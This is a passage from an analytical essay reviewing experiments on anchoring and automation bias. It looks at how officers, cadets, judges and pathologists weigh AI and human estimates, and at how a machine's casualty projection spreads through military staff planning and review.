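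Swedish Defense University's *The intelligence services' assessments are influenced by the organizational culture* describes what appears to be the same experiment, from Martin Bang's doctoral work. Three groups assessed the threat to Swedish military units in Afghanistan. One group received no earlier assessments, and the other two received different amounts of material from them. The group that received none departed furthest from the earlier assessments. The other two stayed close to them but were reluctant to lower the threat level, and most of their members recommended raising it.

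This comes closest to testing anchoring among officers on a military question. However, the anchor came from colleagues rather than a machine, and it was informative, so staying close to it was not necessarily a mistake. Bang, an intelligence officer who has served in Afghanistan, thinks that starting every assessment from scratch would be inexcusable and nearly impossible.

The reluctance to lower the level is harder to defend. Officers who treated the earlier assessment simply as good evidence would revise it downward as readily as upward. Bang suggests that the officers thought it better to be safe than sorry. That is a reason to prepare for a worse threat, but not to believe the threat is worse. The error can also build up over time. For example, a threat level might start at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, with each month's reports equally likely to suggest raising or lowering it by one. Officers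 who accepted every increase and ignored every decrease would reach about 4, on average, after four months, even if the threat had not changed.

The experiment compared officers who had an earlier assessment with officers who did not. It yields no anchoring index because it did not compare a high assessment with a low one. The university's account gives no group sizes, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference could be due to chance.

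Teixeira Weidenholm and Lindquist (2025) found a similar result in their bachelor's thesis at Lund University, *Hur Tungt Väger Ankaret?* ("How heavy is the anchor?"). They asked 85 participants to rate the severity of fictional threats to Sweden's total defence. Some scenarios, chosen at random, came with a high or low rating from an analyst. The high ratings affected the participants' answers, but the low ones had no significant effect. The students suggest that people would rather overestimate a danger than underestimate it. The same pattern would appear if the low ratings were close to what participants would have said anyway.

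*Hur sannolikt är ”sannolikt”?* ("How likely is 'likely'?"), another Lund student thesis (Alak and Svensson, 2021), tested Swedish intelligence staff and a control group. Both groups read six fictional intelligence reports and judged how probable the events were. Their answers depended on whether the report presented the consequences as serious or minor, though when the students tested each intelligence department separately, the effect was significant in only one. This is a framing effect, not anchoring, because participants did not start from a number. It suggests that working in intelligence doesn't make people immune to the way a report presents a problem.

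### First impressions and later reports

Commanders usually keep receiving intelligence for days after they see a projection. Wickens, Ketels and colleagues (2010), in *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration*, simulated this by giving participants seven pieces of information about an enemy threat, one after another. Participants gave the early ones too much weight. This is a mistake when a situation is changing, because the oldest information is the most likely to be out of date. In a second experiment, instructions that stressed the age of the intelligence led participants to weight the latest items better, but some anchoring remained. If the same holds for projections, reminding a commander on Thursday that the 6,000 came from Monday's figures for enemy strength would only partly help.

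The best-known study of this kind with serving analysts is *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989). *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes its design. Army intelligence analysts worked in pairs. They read a battlefield scenario, picked the enemy's most likely line of attack from three routes, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 intelligence items. In each round, three items supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral, so the new evidence favoured neither of the two.

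Confidence was generally high at the start and tended to rise, whichever route a pair had picked. The analysts usually recognized when an item contradicted their choice, but they gave it less weight than supporting items. They often treated contrary reports as neutral, and sometimes as deliberate enemy deception.

A small imbalance of this kind is enough to produce near-certainty. Say a pair thinks the northern route is twice as likely as the southern one, a probability of 67 percent if those are the only two. Each report for the north should double the odds in its favour, and each report for the south should halve them. After nine of each, the odds should still be 2 to 1. But if the pair divides the odds by only 1.5 for each southern report, they grow by a factor of

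(2 / 1.5)⁹ = 13.3

The pair is now 96 percent sure of the north, on evidence that was evenly balanced.

Some of the real analysts' growing confidence may have been justified, because evidence for two of the three routes also counts against the third. A pair that began with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent could reasonably rule out the third route and raise the first from 60 to 67 percent.

The anchor in this study was the analysts' own first judgment. Nobody gave them a number, and no comparison group started from a different one. The result still matters for machine projections if commanders adopt them as their own first view. A commander who has accepted a projection of 6,000 casualties might dismiss later reports of a weak defence as enemy deception.

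Cheikes and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked in intelligence analysis. The participants judged what had caused the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, using 60 items of evidence that arrived in four rounds. These participants also gave more weight to evidence that fitted what they already believed, but their beliefs did not affect whether they read an item as supporting or contradicting an explanation.

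Half of the 24 participants used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method in which analysts score each item of evidence against each explanation in a table. It reduced the bias only among people without professional experience. Each combination of method and experience included only about six people, so this is weak evidence that the technique fails the professionals it was designed for.

### West Point cadets and their switching rates

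The experiments on machine advice about targets used a suitable advice source and suitable participants, but they measured participants' choices, not how they adjusted a number.

In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, 236 West Point cadets each identified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. In most trials they then saw advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The rates the paper gives for what the cadets did next look inconsistent because they have different denominators.

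| Rate | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Any change of answer after advice | 2,072 trials with advice |
| 6.5% and 6.1% | Changes after AI advice and after human advice | Apparently all trials with advice, from either source |
| 3.9% | Changes to a wrong answer after AI advice | 516 easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
| 8.3% | Changes to a wrong answer after AI advice, as predicted by a statistical model | Easier trials in which the AI advice was wrong |
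| 44.4% | No change after correct AI advice | 516 easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |

The denominator for the second row is inferred. The two rates add up to 12.6 percent, roughly the overall rate of 14 percent. In a comparison group from the general public, the corresponding rates of 12.1 and 11.1 percent add up to 23.2 percent, and the overall rate was 23 percent. If the inference is right, the cadets changed their answers in about 13 percent of trials with AI advice and 12 percent of trials with human advice.

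The 8.3 percent figure is the most useful measure of automation bias because it covers only the trials in which people could follow wrong advice. The 3.9 percent figure is lower mainly because its denominator also includes the trials in which the AI was right.

The 44.4 percent that Kahn and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion is probably a large overestimate. It represents 229 of the 516 trials, and the AI's advice was right in only about 258, so the cadets would have had to reject correct advice almost nine times out of ten. More likely, many of them had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. They had got 77 percent of their practice items right, and the researchers counted a cadet as following the advice only if the cadet switched to it.

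The public comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Their model-predicted rate of following wrong AI advice was 18.2 percent, more than twice the cadets' rate. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

Another possibility is that the public needed the advice more. They got only 52 percent of the practice items right, and guessing would have given about 50. A difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice items are a rough measure of ability. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

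The cadets responded more to claims about the adviser's testing than to whether it was a machine. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing testing. This was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other.

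### Strike decisions in Israel and Australia

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the collateral damage would be high.

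Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision aid. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. He adds that the experiments showed no evidence of automation bias, but urges caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

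The participants gave the machine less weight than they gave a person, which fits one meaning of algorithm aversion. But comparing the two sources cannot show whether participants trusted either one the right amount, and they might have approved strikes too readily with both. The result also may not reflect a dislike of machines. Someone deciding whether to approve a strike that could kill many civilians has good reason to ask how the system chose the target, and participants stopped favouring the human source once they had more information.

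A reader of Schneier's blog found the result hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza that operators approved recommendations from Lavender, an Israeli AI targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Even if the reports were right, they could be consistent with the result, because an operator working through a long list of targets in wartime may behave differently from someone considering a few scenarios in a study.

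In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets in Australia watch video clips while aiming a simulated remote weapon. The cadets were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a detectable difference to whether the cadets fired.

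A sample of 81 could easily miss a small effect. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets were confident in what they saw for themselves. A gunner can check a "rifle" label by looking at the person's hands, but a commander has no comparable way to check a forecast of next month's casualties.

None of these three experiments found military personnel deferring to machines wholesale. That offers some reassurance about targeting, but much less about projections. A commander can reject a recommended target without replacing it, but one who distrusts a projection of 6,000 casualties still needs a figure, and the 6,000 may influence it. In Chapman and Johnson's work, civilians who called an anchor uninformative still moved their estimates toward it.

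### Overconfident officials

People's confidence in their own estimates also affects how much a machine's number moves them. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 national security officials, about three-quarters of them active-duty military. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were attending four advanced military education programmes. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

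Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. On Friedman's version of the Brier score, where lower is better, answering "50 percent" to everything earns 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.25. They could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence worsened their scores more than this knowledge improved them.

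The survey measured quick intuitions, as Friedman acknowledges, and officials would put more effort into a real decision. A set of questions with many surprising answers could also make almost anyone look overconfident, but the pattern held for virtually any subset of the more than 250 questions and in all nineteen groups of officials.

Overconfidence of this kind could lead commanders to give a machine's number too little weight, as people who overrated their own judgment did in the fact-checking task. Suppose a commander estimates that a plan has a 90 percent chance of success and a calibrated model estimates 40 percent. If success and failure were equally likely beforehand and the two estimates rest on independent evidence, the combined probability of success is 86 percent, which is close to the commander's own estimate. But if the commander's estimate should have been only 57 percent,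 the combined probability is 47 percent, and the plan is more likely to fail than succeed.

The same thing can happen with casualty estimates. In the earlier example, the error standard deviations were 3,000 for the commander and 1,500 for the machine, and the best weight on the machine was 0.80. A commander who believes their own standard deviation is only 1,000 will calculate a weight of 0.31. That is close to the low weights that security professionals gave to advice in the study by Logg and colleagues, though nobody has shown that overconfidence caused those low weights.

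Friedman also found that the bias was partly correctable. A random subset of officials spent roughly two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence before they began. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). This was a clear improvement, but they would still have scored better by answering "50 percent" every time.

Overconfidence protects against a bad projection only if the commander formed an estimate before seeing it. A commander who sees the slide first may settle on a figure near 6,000, become too sure of it, and discount reports that should have changed it. The Army analysts did much the same with the route they had picked.

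## Whether expertise, time and deliberation weaken the pull

The evidence is mixed on whether expertise and time to deliberate help people resist a bad projection, and most of it comes from civilians such as estate agents, judges and pathologists. If they do help, commanders ought to benefit, because they have usually spent decades in their profession and may have weeks to think about a campaign plan.

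### Estate agents and judges

In 1987, Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and estimate its value after seeing different asking prices. Higher asking prices raised valuations in both groups, and the agents were about as susceptible as the students. Filippova's *Higher CV Worth the Price* lists several later property experiments with similar results. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues, 2019) reports an anchoring index of 0.86 for students and 0.67 for agents, meaning that the agents' valuations moved two-thirds as far as the asking price did.

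*Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited* (Black, 1997) reports that negotiators who knew property well often based their expectations on the asking price and gave little weight to pricing information that was hard to work through. Agents have some reason to use an asking price, because sellers rarely pick one at random, but neglecting other information because it is difficult is less defensible. A commander with a long intelligence annex and a one-line casualty projection could easily give the annex little weight and rely on the projection.

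The best-known experiments on judges used uninformative anchors, so any pull was an error. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave German legal professionals the file of a fictitious woman who had shoplifted for the twelfth time. In one experiment, the participants were practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience, according to the review *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006). They read that the prosecutor wanted either three or nine months on probation, and that this number was random. Those who read nine months gave longer sentences.

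The people who threw dice were junior lawyers, not experienced judges. The dice were loaded to produce a three or a nine, and the lawyers wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand in months. Although 79 percent said the number was irrelevant to their decision, the higher throw added 2.53 months to the sentence, or 42 percent of the six-month gap between the throws.

These experiments were small, with 39 people in the first and 52 in the second, and a sentence for a fictitious shoplifter has no consequences. According to FORRT's entry on *Subliminal anchoring*, a study by two of the same three researchers, two preregistered attempts to replicate it failed. But that study used numbers that people did not consciously notice, so its failure to replicate is only weak evidence about the effect of a number that lawyers wrote down themselves.

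Englich reports that judges with thirteen years of experience who read the same shoplifting file reached decisions ranging from acquittal to fifteen months in prison, so experience had not taught them what the right sentence was. They followed the anchors as closely as junior lawyers did and felt more certain of their decisions.

### Two summaries that disagree

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies of sentences and damages with 8,549 participants. Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the professional group included 244 law students. Journals had probably published too many positive results, and correcting for this reduced the overall effect of a high anchor compared with a low one from 0.91 to 0.62 on Cohen's *d* (nearly the same measure as Hedges' *g*).

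In a doctoral thesis, *The Anchoring Effect*, Townson (2019) came to the opposite conclusion, that expertise makes anchoring worse. Townson combined 84 results from law and other fields, expressing each as a correlation between the anchor people saw and the answer they gave. The average correlation was 0.504 for experts and 0.378 for amateurs.

The table lists these averages alongside some direct comparisons of experts and non-experts. The correlations come from Townson, who took the finance figures from work by Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen.

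| Comparison | Measure | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents and students, Northcraft and Neale's first experiment | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Estate agents and students, their second experiment | Correlation | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Estate agents and students, Da Silva and colleagues | Anchoring index | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Finance professionals and students | Correlation | 0.27 | 0.63 |
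| Legal decisions, anchor compared with no anchor | Cohen's *d* | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Legal decisions, high anchor compared with low | Cohen's *d* | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| All fields, Townson's averages | Correlation | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Experts anchored more than amateurs only in the last row, and much of that gap comes from one study of 191 doctors with a correlation of 0.73. Those doctors are a quarter of all the experts in the thesis, and without them the experts' average falls to about 0.43. The remaining gap may be due to differences in the tasks, since most of the amateurs answered different questions from the experts.

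Correlations and Cohen's *d* can also make experts look more susceptible than novices because experts agree more with one another. For example, if novices see casualty projections 3,000 apart, their average estimates might differ by 1,200, with a standard deviation of 1,500 among those shown each projection, so *d* is 0.8. Experts shown the same projections might differ by 900 on average, with a standard deviation of 900, so *d* is 1.0. The experts have the larger effect size even though their estimates moved less, with an anchoring index of 0.30 compared with 0.40 for the novices. Townson mentions that experts' answers may vary less than other people's but could not correct for it.

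The thesis is therefore good evidence that experts aren't immune, and weak evidence that expertise does harm.

### Knowing the job and knowing the quantity

Comparing professionals with students can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the two groups also differ in age, confidence and much else. To avoid this problem, Mayer and Rebholz created expertise in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* by training some participants before a perceptual estimation task and leaving others untrained. In two preregistered experiments with 567 participants, the trained people anchored less. More extreme anchors had a stronger effect, as in other experiments, but the paper reports no effect of anchor relevance.

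*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* supports this, finding that people who felt more knowledgeable anchored less. This is only a correlation, because no one manipulated how knowledgeable people felt.

One way to reconcile these findings is to separate years in a profession from knowledge of the quantity being estimated. Mayer and Rebholz trained people for the kind of estimate they were about to make. Judges learn the law, the procedures and how to read a defendant, but they are never told the correct sentence. Estate agents are somewhere in between, because they see sale prices but not the "true" value of a particular house. This explanation came after the results, so it still needs a direct test.

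A commander can know a great deal about a battle without knowing the scale of its losses. For example, a commander may correctly judge that a flank attack will cause twice as many casualties as a feint, and a frontal assault twice as many as the flank attack. Casualties of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 fit that judgment, and so do 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. If a slide gives 6,000 for the flank attack, the commander may adopt the second set. These numbers are consistent with one another and with everything the commander knows about tactics, so the slide's influence is hard to notice.

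Few commanders have had the chance to learn from experience how many casualties to expect. An officer may fight one large war in a career, or none, and casualties in smaller wars are a poor guide to those in an assault on a defended city.

A commander's confidence is not a reliable sign of this knowledge either. The national security officials in Friedman's survey were badly overconfident, and the experienced judges were more confident than junior lawyers but no more resistant to anchoring. It is better to ask commanders how often they have estimated this quantity and then learned the answer.

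### Pathologists with ten seconds

Pathologists routinely estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts do this for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

Without the countdown, the AI's number had a weight of 0.41 in the experts' final estimates, and the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.57. With the countdown, the weights were 0.48 and 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthened anchoring.

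Some of that increase may have been sensible, because people should rely more on advice when their own judgment becomes less accurate. When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. If the AI's typical error were 14 points, the earlier formula for the best weight would give 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, which is about the increase observed. The experts were also more accurate when they had the AI's help, and the countdown then raised their average error only from 11.7 to 12.2 points.

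The weights are probably too high, because the experts looked at each image again before giving a final estimate. Say an expert's first estimate was 30 percent and the AI's was 42. On a second look, the expert might have said 41 without any help, just by reading the image better. The calculation would treat this as moving 11 of the 12 points toward the AI. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the images twice without the AI, so it is unclear how often this happened.

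Rosbach and colleagues also counted clear cases of harm, using 25 percent tumour cells as the dividing line because one kind of DNA test requires at least that many. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with the AI, or about 7 percent, an expert switched from the correct side of the line to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, a correct AI estimate led an expert to switch from the wrong side to the right one. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points) than without it (19.4), but 19 cases are too few to rule out chance.

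More experienced experts scored lower on a measure of reliance on the AI that runs from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. This fits the idea that practice estimating the quantity itself weakens anchoring. But the measure counts any change between the two rounds, including a change away from the AI's number, so the experienced experts may just have been more consistent.

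Earlier findings on time pressure are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied on automation more when they were rushed, another in which they relied on it less, and a third in which time pressure had no significant influence on anchoring in price judgments. Time pressure also made no detectable difference in the four studies of insufficient adjustment described earlier. An officer with seconds to judge a strike may rely somewhat more on the machine's number than one with an hour, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that having an hour would remove the pull.

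### Why more thought can fail

Thinking longer helps if it brings up reasons to doubt the anchor, but according to the selective accessibility theory, thinking longer mostly brings up reasons to believe the anchor. In the last of four experiments, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one.

Extra thought could make an estimate worse. For example, a commander might expect 2,000 casualties and know twelve relevant facts, six suggesting heavier losses and six suggesting lighter ones. Each fact the commander recalls raises or lowers the estimate by 200. A slide showing 6,000 makes the facts suggesting heavier losses twice as easy to recall.

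| Facts recalled | For heavier losses | For lighter losses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2,200 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 2,600 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 2,000 |

A commander who thinks three times as long ends up further from the original estimate and has more reasons to feel sure of their own judgment. The bias disappears only when the commander has recalled everything, including the facts that the slide made harder to remember.

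Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, looked for this effect by changing people's moods. Earlier research had found that sad people tend to process information more thoroughly than happy ones. In the first of two studies, 163 junior lawyers and students of other subjects wrote about a happy or sad event in their lives, then sentenced the same shoplifter after seeing a prosecutor's demand of three or nine months.

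| Group | Mood | Average sentence after 3 months | Average sentence after 9 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Sad | 3.07 | 6.19 | 3.12 |
| Students | Happy | 5.02 | 5.28 | 0.26 |
| Junior lawyers | Sad | 4.85 | 7.44 | 2.59 |
| Junior lawyers | Happy | 5.42 | 8.60 | 3.18 |

The happy students barely responded to the demand, while the lawyers followed it in either mood. Englich and Soder think experts process information in their own field in much the same way whatever their mood. The lawyers also had a better reason to follow the number, since they knew a prosecutor's demand is usually informative.

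The second study measured how long 120 students spent comparing an anchor with the quantity they had to estimate. Few of them knew the height of the Brandenburg Gate, and on that question sad students took longer than happy ones and anchored more. Anchors 40 metres apart moved the sad students' estimates by 24 metres and the happy students' by 8 metres. When students estimated the rent of a student apartment, mood made no difference to the time they took, and both groups anchored.

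This weakly supports the idea that more thought can mean more anchoring. Mood changes more than how hard people think, nobody timed the lawyers, and the key result in both studies was barely statistically significant. The large experiment on moderators also counts somewhat against selective accessibility.

Other evidence suggests that a thoughtful temperament does not protect against anchoring. In their 2024 replication, Röseler and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were no less prone to anchoring than others, and that warning people in advance did not help. So a commander who spends another evening with the same slide may become more confident without judging any better. Spending the evening finding out how strong the enemy's defences are is more likely to help, because it adds information that the slide did not bring to mind.

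### Accountability and feedback

Commanders answer for their decisions in a way that participants in experiments do not, but there is little direct evidence on whether this weakens anchoring. Bonuses for accuracy had little or no effect in the large experiment on moderators, but losing a small bonus is far less serious than having to explain a failed assault to an inquiry.

Courts are a closer parallel, because judges work in public and higher courts can overturn their sentences. Englich cites two analyses of real court files in which judges gave heavy weight to the sentences prosecutors requested. Accountability evidently did not make the judges ignore those requests, but prosecutors know their cases, so the judges may have been right to give the requests weight.

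Accountability could even strengthen the pull if commanders must justify overruling the model but not agreeing with it, because they then have a good reason to stay near its number. In the experiment where people checked emissions figures, having to correct the errors they flagged made them accept more wrong figures.

The case for feedback rests partly on the training experiments and partly on arithmetic. An artillery officer who forecasts ammunition use three days ahead could check about 100 forecasts a year against actual use. If the forecasts typically miss by 300 shells and the errors are independent, averaging 100 of them would show the officer's usual bias to within about 30 shells. A general with one campaign to learn from would have only one error and could not separate bias from luck. Even the artillery officer's feedback depends on the accuracy of the unit's ammunition records.

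Experience should therefore protect commanders best on quantities they often estimate and later check. When estimating casualties in a large war, a senior commander is more like the judges than like Mayer and Rebholz's trained participants.

Such a commander can still use expertise to check the model's inputs. In the loss-table example, the projection depended heavily on whether the enemy held an ordinary position or a fortified zone. A commander who cannot tell which total is closer to the truth may know very well whether the enemy has had time to dig in.

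## How a first estimate passes through staff work and group discussion

A machine's estimate usually reaches the commander through other officers, who copy it, build on it and sometimes change it. They may correct a bad number before the commander sees it, but they may also base so many other figures on it that correcting the original no longer helps much.

### From casualty projection to hospital beds

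US Army staffs plan in seven steps. *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual the Army has since replaced, lists them as receipt of the mission, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis of those courses, comparison, approval and orders production. The analysis of courses of action includes a wargame, in which the staff plays out each one against the enemy's likely responses. The last three steps are much the same in *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a newer Army reference guide.

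Suppose that during mission analysis a model projects 10,000 casualties for a 30-day operation, and the personnel section adopts the figure as its casualty estimate. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Health System Support Planning* (2020), medical planners derive their patient estimate from the personnel section's casualty estimate, leaving out the dead and missing, then use it to calculate how much medical support is needed.

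If 4,500 of the 10,000 casualties need a hospital, that is 150 a day. If they stay ten days on average, about 1,500 will be in hospital at a time, and a margin of 20 percent brings the requirement to 1,800 beds. If an ambulance can move 12 patients a day, the force needs 13 ambulances. If 2,500 of the casualties return to duty, it needs 7,500 replacements. The proportions are invented, but they show how the requirements for beds, ambulances and replacements can all depend on one projection.

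| Requirement | Projection of 10,000 | Projection of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds | 1,800 | 720 |
| Ambulances | 13 | 5 |
| Replacements | 7,500 | 3,000 |

A logistics officer who reads "1,800 beds" can't see the 10,000 it was calculated from. The three requirements are consistent because each is the same projection multiplied by a different planning factor, but their agreement could look like confirmation. The projection can also feed further estimates, since the *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) mentions Army tools for forecasting medical supplies, water and evacuation fuel.

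One useful safeguard in the medical manual is that planners are supposed to work out what they need before they look at what they have, so the number of beds on hand should not become an anchor for the number required. This does not correct an error in the casualty estimate itself. Planners can also request a separate Army tool that estimates casualties from factors such as terrain, weather and the length of the operation. It could serve as an independent check, as long as nobody gives it the first model's assumptions.

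### Where the source and the uncertainty drop out

The wargame may share the assumptions of the projection it appears to test. The Dupuy Institute points out that US doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power and leaves it largely to judgment, although these estimates strongly affect wargame results. If the staff uses the same estimate of enemy strength in the model and the wargame, similar losses in both are weak evidence that either is right.

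The staff can compare plans in a decision matrix, a table that scores each plan on several criteria. Suppose the model projects 10,000 casualties for one plan and 7,000 for another. The second plan then scores better on casualties, medical support and replacements, but all three scores come from the same pair of projections, so the matrix counts the same difference three times.

By the briefing, the staff has condensed its work into conclusions. Under the medical manual, planners are to conclude whether they can support the operation, which plan they can support best, and which deficiencies the commander must know about. The list does not include the source of the casualty estimate or a range around it. Assumptions belong in an earlier part of the document, and staffs are supposed to keep them current in a running estimate, a continuous assessment of the situation. But many staffs put their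 running estimates away after mission analysis, according to The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022). If the medical staff does this, the 1,800 beds go into the order without the assumption that the enemy holds a fortified zone.

The number can also leave the headquarters early. The manual tells medical planners to send out parts of the plan as soon as they have settled them, so that other headquarters can start work sooner. A subordinate hospital may therefore be planning for 1,800 beds before anyone has reviewed the projection of 10,000. If the commander later cuts the projection to 6,000, someone has to find and recalculate every figure that depends on it.

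Officers may also change a number to suit their superiors. Gallitelli describes how American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy casualties and understated their own for this reason, and cites a finding that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure of success. Somebody could in principle have checked those reports, but nobody can check a projection until the battle is over, so a projection is easier to distort.

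### Three reviews of one number

Suppose three officers review the 10,000 in turn. Each has an independent view of 4,000, and each moves the figure 30 percent of the way from the number received toward that view. The first reviewer passes on 8,200, the second 6,940 and the third 6,058. After *n* reviews, the figure is

4,000 + 6,000 × 0.7ⁿ

The estimate would need seven reviews to come within 500 of the 4,000 that every reviewer believes is right. The commander sees 6,058 and may hear that three officers have checked it, without learning that all three expected 4,000.

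The estimate of 6,058 may still be a good one. In it, the machine's number has a weight of 0.34, and the three officers' own estimates have weights of 0.15, 0.21 and 0.30, in the order they reviewed it. If the machine and the officers were equally accurate and made independent errors, the best estimate would be their plain average, 5,500. But 6,058 would be too low if the machine were much more accurate than the officers.

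These weights depend on the number and order of reviews, not on anyone's accuracy. Six reviews of the same kind would produce 4,706, though the machine is no less accurate in a headquarters with more layers. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a similar prediction from models of iterated learning, in which each person learns only from the previous person's output. Under these models, the chain should drift toward what the learners already expect and away from the evidence.

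Chains can do better when each person collects new evidence. The same paper describes an earlier experiment with unfamiliar video games. In each chain, eight people took turns, and each had only two lives before writing advice for the next player. Performance rose along these chains almost as fast as for individuals with unlimited lives. Reviewers are more like those players when they call the intelligence section to ask about the enemy's minefields than when they lower the figure because it feels high.

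### Why agreement after exposure adds little

In the chain, we assumed that seeing the number didn't affect the reviewers' own views. Now suppose that each reviewer would have estimated 4,000 without seeing the incoming figure, but gives that figure a weight of 0.35 when forming a view. The other assumptions stay the same.

| Reviewer | Figure received | Reviewer's own view | Figure passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
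| First | 10,000 | 6,100 | 8,830 |
| Second | 8,830 | 5,691 | 7,888 |
| Third | 7,888 | 5,361 | 7,130 |

The final figure is now 7,130 instead of 6,058. If the commander asks the reviewers privately what they think, they will give sincere answers between 5,361 and 6,100, and none of them will mention 4,000.

Their approval is also worth less. Imagine that the true figure is either about 10,000 or about 4,000, with equal chances, and that the reviewers can only approve or reject the 10,000. Working independently, each would approve it 70 percent of the time if it were right and 30 percent of the time if it were wrong. Three approvals would multiply the odds that it is right by

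(0.70 / 0.30)³ = 12.7

and raise the probability from 50 to 93 percent. If the reviewers see the number first, they might approve it 95 percent of the time when it is right and 80 percent of the time when it is wrong. Three approvals then multiply the odds by only

(0.95 / 0.80)³ = 1.7

and the probability rises to 63 percent.

An objection from one of these reviewers is much stronger evidence than an approval, because they reject a wrong figure 20 percent of the time and a correct one only 5 percent of the time. After two approvals and one objection, the probability that the 10,000 figure is correct is only 26 percent, even though a commander counting votes would see a two-to-one majority for it.

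### When discussion corrects an anchor

Officers also discuss estimates together, but the experiments on whether this weakens anchoring are all civilian. Lukas Meub and Till Proeger's *Are groups ‘less behavioral’?* (2017) found that groups anchored less than individuals on questions of fact but just as much on probabilities and prices. According to an outline of an earlier version, *Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral?* (2015), groups of three and individuals answered five questions of each kind, with small payments for accuracy. The anchors were the 15th and 85th percentiles of answers given without an anchor. Over all 15 questions, the anchoring index was 0.34 for groups and 0.52 for individuals.

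The difference between facts and judgments makes sense if someone with the correct answer can persuade the others only by proving it. Suppose each of five officers independently has a 70 percent chance of accepting an inflated projection. If any officer who spots the mistake can prove it to the rest, the group accepts the projection only when all five miss it, which happens 17 percent of the time. If nobody can prove it and the majority decides, the group accepts the projection 84 percent of the time, more often than one officer alone would. But if each officer had only a 30 percent chance of accepting the projection, a majority would accept it only 16 percent of the time. Majority decisions reinforce whichever view is already more common, and showing everyone the same slide beforehand can make the inflated projection the more common view.

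Some errors in a casualty projection are easier to prove to the rest of the staff than others. An officer who notices that someone typed 60,000 enemy soldiers instead of 6,000 can show the others the intelligence report, but one who thinks the enemy will surrender early has nothing comparable to show them.

*The anchoring-bias in groups* (de Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu, 2018) reports three studies of group decisions, which found that cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors. The effect was weaker when members had to account for how they reached their decision, or when they were competing with one another. The studies found evidence that the anchor influenced members' own preferences early on, but no evidence that it biased the information they exchanged. If staffs work the same way, a frank and balanced discussion may still start from views that the first estimate has shifted.

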